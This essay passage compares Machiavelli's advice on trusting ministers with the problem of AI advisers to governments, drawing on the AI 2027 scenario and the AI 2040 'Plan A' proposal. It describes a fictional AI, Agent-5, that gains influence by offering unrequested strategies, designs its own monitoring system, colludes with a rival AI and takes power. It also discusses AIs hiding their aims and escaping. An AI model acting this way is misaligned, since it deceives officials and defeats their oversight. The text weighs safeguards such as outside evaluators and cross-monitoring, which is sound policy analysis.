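Machiavelli says a prince can never trust a minister who thinks more about himself than about the prince and looks for his own advantage in everything he does. The prince should also give a good minister enough honours and wealth that he doesn't want more and fears any change of ruler. This works on someone who would lose his fortune if the prince fell, but it wouldn't work on Agent-5, which can get far more by taking over than any president could offer it.

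Machiavelli says a prince doesn't have to be brilliant to apply the test, but he does have to be able to tell good advice from bad. Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, could do this, and people thought him wise for choosing Antonio da Venafro as his minister. Officials can judge advice from a human economist whose reasoning they can follow, but not research that no human understands.

Machiavelli advises a prince to guard against flatterers by choosing a few wise people and letting them tell him the truth, but only about what he asks. If everyone could speak this freely, they would stop respecting him. The prince should question his advisers closely and then make up his own mind.

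An official could do something similar by asking the same question of several advisers that can't communicate with each other. It also matters who picks the subject, because Agent-5 gains influence partly by suggesting strategies and political deals that nobody requested.

Machiavelli also comes close to describing capture by service. He writes that a prince who isn't wise himself can't be well advised, unless he happens to leave everything to one very able man. The prince might be well governed, but not for long, because that man would soon take the state from him. Machiavelli's solution is a wise prince, which is little help if the adviser is far more intelligent than any prince could be.

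### Limits set in advance

The best time to limit a useful AI adviser is before officials depend on it. A government could decide from the start that no AI may control weapons, government payments or the system that monitors it. These limits would apply even if nobody became suspicious, so they would also reduce the damage from undiscovered lies.

Authority could also expire unless officials renew it. If the Oversight Committee's rules had required seven votes to continue with Agent-4, the same votes from its ten members would have stopped it. But the members might have voted differently under that rule, or changed it.

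Officials also have to remain able to manage without the adviser. A department could switch it off for one week every three months and have its staff do the work. The department would lose about 8% of the adviser's benefit each year, but it would learn which jobs only the adviser could still do. Having several suppliers helps too. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the US government signed agreements in August 2025 for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. It could drop one fairly easily, but dropping all three would be much harder once whole departments relied on them.

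Limits like these put whoever accepts them at a disadvantage against rivals who don't, so they work best when they bind both sides. A rule against using the adviser, for example, would have bound both Senate candidates. Officials are also most tempted to waive limits in an emergency, when the adviser is most useful. The generals in *AI 2027* face this temptation when they hear about China's new weapons. A limit is more likely to last if the person who benefits from waiving it needs the agreement of someone else, such as a court or the opposition party.

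### Independent checks

The main remedy for deception is to have someone independent check the adviser's claims. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch evaluates the government's AI models but also has the means and motive to give them secret loyalties. The foundation therefore wants an evaluator outside the executive branch.

The foundation's principle is that whoever benefits from a favourable result shouldn't run the test. The foundation is worried about officials who corrupt an AI, but the principle also applies to an AI that corrupts officials. OpenBrain breaks this rule by letting Agent-5 design much of the system meant to monitor it. An outside evaluator would still find it technically difficult to detect deception in a very capable AI, but it wouldn't be relying on that AI's own tools.

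An outside finding also makes resistance easier. A minister who wants to suspend a popular adviser can cite the evaluator's report. Without it, she would have only a hunch and would risk being called a luddite. But if the adviser's interests were already public and its advice was good, the report would only give officials another reason to depend on it.

### What Plan A does about AI advisers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, the slowdown that the group recommended in July 2026. The plan calls for many more AI advisers. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, gives his own account of the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his account, forecasting tools grow into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and the media use to guide their decisions. The hope is that trustworthy AIs could convince people that good policies would work, and so give politicians the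 will to adopt them.

These advisers would have much the same role as Agent-5, but with far more safeguards. In the mid-2030s, governments would stop making AIs more capable once the AIs were about as good as the best human experts. The AIs would run in guarded datacentres, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to humans. Developers would keep the AIs' reasoning readable, and test teams would constantly try to break the security. If an AI still made progress towards escaping, humans would be prepared to trade with it, which is a little like Machiavelli's advice to make a minister rich.

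Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart show how AIs from different countries might collude, so having them watch each other isn't enough by itself. Plan A also requires developers to publish how they train their models. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredients list on food. He expects many companies to offer equally good AIs, so an official who distrusted one adviser could switch to another without falling behind her rivals.

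Giving up AI altogether would be much harder. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, which *Introducing Plan A* puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Although Plan A makes deception easier to catch, it also makes useful AI harder to refuse, because a government that switched off its AIs would take away most voters' income.

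The plan does have the United States and China destroy the computing power built since their agreement began, if that agreement breaks down. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new datacentres, or America might build its datacentres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war. A rival would have few qualms about using the switch, but a president whose voters lived on the dividend might never destroy their own country's datacentres. The arrangement is meant to stop countries from racing again if the deal fails, so it wouldn't help an official who had begun to doubt her adviser while the deal was working well.

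Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other matters of sovereignty, while humans continue to make everyday policy. If that confidence is misplaced, officials will have given lasting power to misaligned AIs, much as they do in the race ending. Kokotajlo accepts that misaligned AIs might hide their aims until they no longer needed to. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A.
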